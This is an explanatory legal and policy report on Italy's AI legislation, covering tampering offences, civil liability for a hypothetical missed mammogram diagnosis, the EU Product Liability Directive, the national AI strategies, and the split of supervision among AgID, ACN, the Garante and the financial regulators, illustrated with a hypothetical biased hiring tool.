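The tampering offence may also face a constitutional challenge. In article 24, Parliament asked for crimes centred on failing to adopt or update safety measures, and set no maximum sentence. The government added active tampering, with up to ten years in prison. According to Rinaldini, the government justifies this in its explanatory report as a "closing" provision, needed so that outsiders who manipulate a system do not escape punishment. The government can also rely on Parliament's broader instruction to regulate unlawful uses of AI. That defence is plausible, but defendants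 have a serious argument, based on the wording of article 24, that the government exceeded its powers.

Companies can be liable too. In the draft that Rinaldini describes, the fine for an article 437-bis offence was 600 to 1,000 "quotas". Each quota is worth about €258 to €1,549, depending on the company's finances, so the fine could range from roughly €155,000 to €1.5 million. The fine for deepfakes was 200 to 700 quotas. Courts could also bar a company from public contracts or subsidies, but not from trading altogether. A company can be liable even if nobody identifies the individual responsible, which matters when one firm builds a model, another adapts it and a third uses it.

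### A patient harmed by a diagnostic system

The decree's civil rules mainly help people prove their claims. In its *Relazione illustrativa* (2026), the government describes them as procedural. The grounds for liability therefore stay in existing law, chiefly the Civil Code. An injured person can ask a judge to order access to technical documents, including those on risk management and human oversight. If the other side refuses, the judge can weigh this as evidence. The decree also presumes a causal link between a breach and the harm, lets people sue near where they live, and allows direct claims against the responsible party's liability insurer.

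Suppose a hospital in Bologna uses a high-risk AI system to read mammograms. The system marks a scan as clear, and the radiologist agrees. Fourteen months later, another hospital finds a tumour that was visible on the first scan, and the patient now needs harsher treatment.

Her easiest target is probably the hospital. Under a 2017 law on medical liability, she has to show that its care caused her harm, and the hospital then has to show that it was not to blame. She can already sue the hospital's insurer directly. The decree matters more if she sues the company that made the system:

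| Basis of the claim | What the patient must prove against the maker |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary fault liability | Her harm, the maker's negligence, and that the negligence caused the harm |
| Ordinary fault liability with Decree 160/2026 | Her harm and the maker's breach of a relevant duty; the court presumes the causal link |
| Strict liability | Her harm, and that the system caused it |

Under ordinary fault liability, an injured patient has to find the mistake in a product she has never seen. The maker holds the test results and can also blame the radiologist, because article 7 of Law 132/2025 leaves every medical decision to the doctor.

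With the decree, she can ask for those test results. If they show that the maker hardly tested the system on dense breast tissue like hers, she still has to establish that this breached a duty, probably with the help of a paid expert. If she does, the maker has to show that better testing would have made no difference. This is an improvement for her, but it may come slowly. Parliament told the government to take account of the AI Act's duties when writing these rules, and for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices, those duties start only in August 2028.

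Under strict liability, she would not have to argue about testing, but she would still have to show that an earlier diagnosis would have improved her prospects. The decree's presumption could help her more on that point than strict liability would, if courts apply it to the whole chain from the breach to the injury.

Italian law already contains rules close to strict liability, and the draft decree's preamble cites them. Under article 2050 of the Civil Code, someone who carries out a dangerous activity must pay for the harm it causes unless they prove that they took every suitable precaution. Article 2051 makes the person in charge of a thing liable for the harm it causes unless they prove that an unforeseeable, unavoidable event was responsible. But a court might well decide that reading mammograms with software is not a dangerous activity, and the hospital, not the software's maker, is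 in charge of the installed system.

### Bertolini's case for strict liability

Andrea Bertolini, the DIRPOLIS private lawyer, published *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, in July 2025. It argues for EU-wide strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator responsible to the victim. Its main reasons are legal certainty, efficiency and avoiding different rules in each member state. The victim would know whom to sue, and the companies involved could divide the cost among themselves afterwards.

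The study appeared more than a year before the decree, but its argument applies well to the decree. The decree combines access to evidence with a presumption of causation, and so closely resembles the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and abandoned in 2025. The decree keeps the dispute over fault that Bertolini wants to remove, and it applies only in Italy. A patient in Lyon with the same injury from the same system cannot rely on the Italian presumption merely because the maker also sells in Italy.

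The main difficulty with strict liability is deciding what the operator should pay for. Every screening system misses some tumours, as radiologists do. If the operator pays for every miss, a hospital could face more claims after adopting a system that misses fewer tumours than its doctors do. Bertolini's approach makes most sense if the operator can insure against those claims and spread the cost across the patients who benefit.

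Insurers are not yet ready for that. Antonio Rosario De Pascalis, head of research at Ivass, Italy's insurance supervisor, warned in September 2026 that they lacked reliable data on how often advanced AI causes damage and how much it costs. One faulty model used by thousands of businesses could also produce thousands of related claims at once, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. De Pascalis also expects causation to be hard to establish when many companies contributed to the same system. Making a single operator answerable would at least simplify that for victims. The decree's direct claim against insurers is of limited use because, as NT+ Diritto's *Danni da intelligenza artificiale* (2026) points out, the draft did not require anyone to buy cover, so the patient would have no insurer to sue if the maker of the mammogram system were uninsured.

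### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) will soon give the patient another way to seek compensation. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The maker of a defective product is liable even if the maker was not negligent.

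The patient must prove a defect, her harm and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier than it appears from the table. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose evidence. If the maker refuses, or if the system did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court presumes a defect. It can also presume a defect, the causal link or both if she shows they are likely and technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The maker can rebut these presumptions.

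For claims against makers, the directive overlaps heavily with the Italian decree and will often be the better route, because the patient does not have to prove fault. The decree is still useful against a business that used the system carelessly but did not make it. The directive still falls short of what Bertolini proposes. A missed tumour does not by itself prove the system defective, since the test is the safety that people are entitled to expect. The maker can also normally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

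The date the system went on the market may decide which rules the patient can use. If the maker supplied it to the hospital in 2025, the old product liability rules apply even to a scan taken in 2027, unless the maker has since changed the system so substantially that it counts as a new product.

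## The national AI strategies and the choice of supervisors

Under Law 132/2025, two government agencies, the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) and the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN), help write the national AI strategy. They also supervise AI systems under the AI Act, including in public offices that the strategy encourages to adopt AI. Italian governments had produced three strategy documents before any statute required one.

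### The three strategies

In July 2020 the Ministry of Economic Development published proposals for an Italian AI strategy by a group of 30 experts it had appointed. The group made 82 recommendations, argued for trustworthy AI that serves social and environmental goals, and proposed a national AI institute. It could only advise and had no budget to commit. The closest equivalent to the proposed institute today is the Ai4Industry foundation in Turin, though it concentrates on AI for industry. Andrea Bertolini of DIRPOLIS sits on its board.

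In November 2021 Mario Draghi's government approved the Strategic Programme for Artificial Intelligence 2022–2024, which the ministers for research, economic development and innovation had prepared together. Its 24 policies were meant to train and attract researchers, fund research, and get businesses and public offices to use AI. Much of the money was to come from Italy's EU-financed pandemic recovery plan. The clearest result is FAIR, a research partnership of universities, public research bodies and companies that received about €115 million from the plan. This funding was temporary because the plan ended in 2026.

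Giorgia Meloni's government appointed a new committee of 14 experts, coordinated by Gianluigi Greco, a computer scientist at the University of Calabria. Their Italian Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2024–2026 came out in July 2024, three months after the government approved the bill that became Law 132/2025. It covers research, public administration, business and training, and puts more weight on Italian-made models and small companies than the earlier documents did.

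Two of the 14 had links to Sant'Anna. Silvestro Micera is a professor of bioengineering there, and Maria Chiara Carrozza is a former rector. Neither is a lawyer or a member of DIRPOLIS, so the school contributed to the strategy through its engineers.

The 2024 strategy had no overall budget of its own. The government pointed instead to €1 billion of venture capital, which it later wrote into Law 132/2025. That money buys stakes in companies such as start-ups. It does not pay for training teachers or installing hospital software, which were also among the strategy's goals.

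### The strategy as a legal duty

Until 2025, a government could let its AI strategy lapse without breaking any law. Article 19 of Law 132/2025 now requires the prime minister's department for digital policy to write the strategy and keep it up to date, in agreement with AgID and ACN. The department must consult the ministers for enterprise and for universities, and the defence minister on systems with both civilian and military uses. A committee of ministers then approves the strategy at least every two years.

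With AgID's help, the same department monitors whether the government carries out the strategy, and it sends the results to Parliament every year. This may be the most useful part of the article, because none of the three earlier documents came with a legal duty to report. But Parliament does not vote on the strategy, and the Garante is not among the bodies the department must consult.

In 2024, the experts had proposed a foundation to carry out their strategy. Article 19 instead sets up a second committee of ministers, chaired by the prime minister or a delegate, to steer the publicly supervised or funded bodies that already work on AI. The committee gets no new money, and its members are unpaid.

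The current strategy runs only to the end of 2026, but Article 19 sets no start date for the two-year period within which a new one must be approved. Approval was due in July 2026 if the period began when the current strategy was published, but the government has until October 2027 if it began when the law took effect. Article 19 attaches no consequence to missing either date, so the duty is mostly political.

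The government now presents its legislation as part of the strategy. The Consiglio dei Ministri's *Comunicato stampa del CdM n. 177/2026* (2026), the press release on the decrees it had just approved in draft, calls training the condition that makes the national strategy possible. One of those decrees accordingly covers AI lessons for pupils and courses for teachers, and it also sets out the powers of Italy's AI supervisors.

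### Who supervises AI

Article 20 of the law named the supervisors, and Legislative Decree 179/2026 gave them their detailed powers. The government issued the decree on 7 October 2026, and it took effect on 23 October. Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act* sets out the division of work in the final text.

AgID is the notifying authority. Under the draft decree, it could audit the bodies that certify AI systems at any time, and limit, suspend or withdraw their approval. Article 20 also makes AgID responsible for promoting AI.

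ACN is the general market surveillance authority and Italy's contact point with the EU. Under the draft, it acts on its own initiative or after a complaint or serious incident. It can also ask the Guardia di Finanza, Italy's financial police, for help.

The Bank of Italy supervises high-risk AI in banking, CONSOB in securities markets and IVASS in insurance. This follows the AI Act, which normally leaves AI used in financial services to the authorities that already supervise those services.

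The Garante supervises the sensitive uses of AI in policing, border control and justice for which the AI Act requires an independent body. Article 20 had only preserved the Garante's existing powers, and the decree added this new role.

### A hiring tool and its supervisors

Suppose a logistics company in Verona buys software to rank 900 applicants for 30 jobs. The software gives a low score to a woman who spent three years out of work with a small child, and nobody calls her for an interview.

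| What she or the company wants to know | Who deals with it |
| --- | --- |
| Did the software's maker test it properly and use suitable data? | ACN, once the high-risk duties apply in December 2027 |
| Is the body that certified the software competent? | AgID, but the maker of a hiring tool normally assesses it without an outside certifier |
| Did the company use her personal data lawfully, and did software alone reject her? | The Garante, under the GDPR |
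| Did the company discriminate against her? | The labour courts |
| Does the software break EU rules, if its maker also built the general-purpose model inside it? | The European Commission's AI Office |

The Garante's powers here come from the GDPR, not from its new role under the AI Act, because hiring is not one of the sensitive uses reserved for it. Those powers already apply, so for about another year the applicant has more to gain from complaining to the Garante than to ACN.

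A bank that used the same tool to hire cashiers would probably also answer to ACN, because recruiting staff is not a financial service. If the bank used AI to decide who gets a mortgage, the Bank of Italy would supervise that use.

The decree also adds protections for workers. Article 40 of the draft, as described in Garante Privacy's *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026), required a person with real and independent authority to take the final decision on hiring, dismissal or a change of contract. The employer had to explain the decision in terms the worker could understand, including AI's role and the factors it had considered. If a manager simply approves the software's top 30 names without looking at the others, a court could reasonably find that the software made the decision.

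It may still be hard to find out why the software marked her down. Article 49 of the draft extended trade secret protection to the data, algorithms and methods used to train AI systems, if they met the usual conditions for a trade secret. The company could know that the gap in her career counted against her without knowing why the maker's model gave it so much weight. But the EU's Court of Justice held in 2025 that a company citing trade secrets to resist a GDPR request must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

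### Penalties

The AI Act sets the maximum fines, and the decree sets out how Italian authorities impose them. *AI Act dal 2 agosto 2026, obblighi in vigore e rinvii* (Fabi, 2026) gives the maximum as 7% of turnover, but that limit applies only to breaches of the bans. For most other breaches, including breaches of the duties for high-risk systems, the limit is €15 million or 3%. Giving an authority false or misleading information carries a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1%.

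Large companies face whichever figure is higher, and small ones whichever is lower. If the maker of the hiring tool is a start-up with a turnover of €2 million, its maximum fine for inadequate testing is €60,000. If its software also read applicants' emotions from video interviews, it could be fined up to €140,000 under the ban on emotion recognition at work, which already applies.

Under the draft, the authorities publish their penalties on their websites. They leave out names if publication would do disproportionate harm, create a cybersecurity risk or compromise a criminal investigation. Each independent regulator follows its own procedure, so two companies that break the same rule may defend themselves under different procedures.

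### The case for AgID and ACN

The government's choice has practical advantages. ACN employs people who test software and respond to attacks, and article 20 expressly links its work on AI to cybersecurity. An attacker who corrupts the data behind a medical or transport system creates both an AI failure and a security failure, so it makes sense for one agency to investigate both. Italy also avoided the years it can take to set up and staff a new authority.

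Coordination is another advantage. When the cabinet first approved the decrees in June 2026, journalist Federica Meta's article *Intelligenza artificiale, il governo vara la cornice italiana* (2026) described the model as public governance coordinated by ACN and AgID. Both agencies must agree to the strategy, so they can warn ministers early that a planned use of AI would break the rules.

The argument from technical skill is good for some systems but weak for others. The hiring tool in Verona could be secure against hackers and still penalise women for career breaks. To detect this, an inspector needs statistics and knowledge of discrimination law more than experience with cyberattacks. ACN's security background does not provide that expertise, though the agency can hire people who have it or borrow them from universities.

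### The case for an independent authority

The opposing argument is that the supervisors should be independent of the government. The prime minister appoints the heads of both AgID and ACN, whereas Parliament elects the members of the Garante. In its paper on the bill, Deputati PD, the opposition Democratic Party's group in the Chamber, argues that no government agency should manage AI, whoever is prime minister, and calls for a single independent authority. It also complains that the law splits powers among too many bodies. Studio Cataldi describes much the same arrangement more favourably, as a coordinated model with several centres.

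In March 2024, a few weeks before the government approved the bill, the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, wrote to Parliament and the government to offer the authority as AI supervisor. He said it had the expertise and independence the role required.

The details of article 20 support the critics. It creates a committee to coordinate the supervisors. The permanent members are the directors of AgID and ACN and the head of the prime minister's digital department, and the financial regulators attend when a matter concerns them. The Garante has no seat, although the committee's work does not affect the Garante's powers. AgID must also promote AI in general, and ACN must promote it in cybersecurity. Article 6 excludes ACN's use of AI to protect national security in cyberspace from the law's general scope. ACN must still respect fundamental rights and the freedom of democratic debate in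 that work, and a separate regulation is to set out how the law's principles apply to that use of AI.

None of this makes the choice unlawful, because the AI Act requires a supervisor as independent as a data protection authority only for the sensitive uses. According to Italian press reports, the European Commission made the same point about those uses in its November 2024 opinion on the bill. The decree removed the most serious legal objection by giving their supervision to the Garante. The critics thus won part of the argument, since the government's agencies will not be the market surveillance authorities for facial recognition by the police.

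A large group of public uses remains outside the Garante's new role. If the national social security institute used AI to decide who qualifies for a disability benefit, for example, the system would be high-risk and ACN would supervise it. ACN, an agency under the prime minister, would then have to decide whether to order changes to a system that another part of the state relied on and that the strategy might have encouraged. ACN might well do this properly, but if it cleared the system, a claimant would have less reason to trust that decision than the same decision from a body the government could not replace. This is a good argument for moving supervision of the state's own high-risk systems to an independent authority, but a much weaker one for moving supervision of toys, lifts or private hiring software.

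### The Garante's conditions

On 14 July 2026, at the government's request, the Garante gave a favourable opinion on the draft decree with four conditions, without reopening the whole dispute. It wanted to be able to issue guidelines, as the other supervisors can, and to follow its usual procedure for fines, including the rules on where the money goes.

Another of the Garante's conditions concerned the "sandbox" that AgID and ACN jointly run, a controlled setting in which companies can try out AI systems under supervision. The draft left the Garante out. The Garante asked only for what the AI Act already required, which is that data protection authorities take part when a test involves personal data. Testing a hiring tool, for example, would almost always involve such data.

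In the last condition, the Garante asked the government to state whether the Italian state would be directly responsible for assessing some biometric systems meant for the police or immigration authorities. Under the AI Act, the market surveillance authority also certifies these systems. In its new role, the Garante may therefore have to approve a facial recognition system and later investigate it, and these tasks could conflict.

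The Garante also suggested, without making it a condition, that article 40 cover evaluations that significantly affect a worker's job. Otherwise an employer could use only software to give a warehouse worker a poor rating, then have a manager dismiss him because of that rating.

A lack of money may limit all the supervisors more than the wording of their powers does. The government's draft technical report, *Bozza D.lgs. IA autorita formazione lavoro Relazione tecnica* (2026), says that the authorities must carry out their new tasks with their existing staff and funds. The Garante replied in its July opinion, adopted with one of its four seats empty, that its funding was already insufficient. In 2025 it answered 4,288 complaints and handled 145,846 reports, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. Having the Garante supervise the rest of the state's high-risk systems would make supervision more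 independent, but without more staff it could make it slower.
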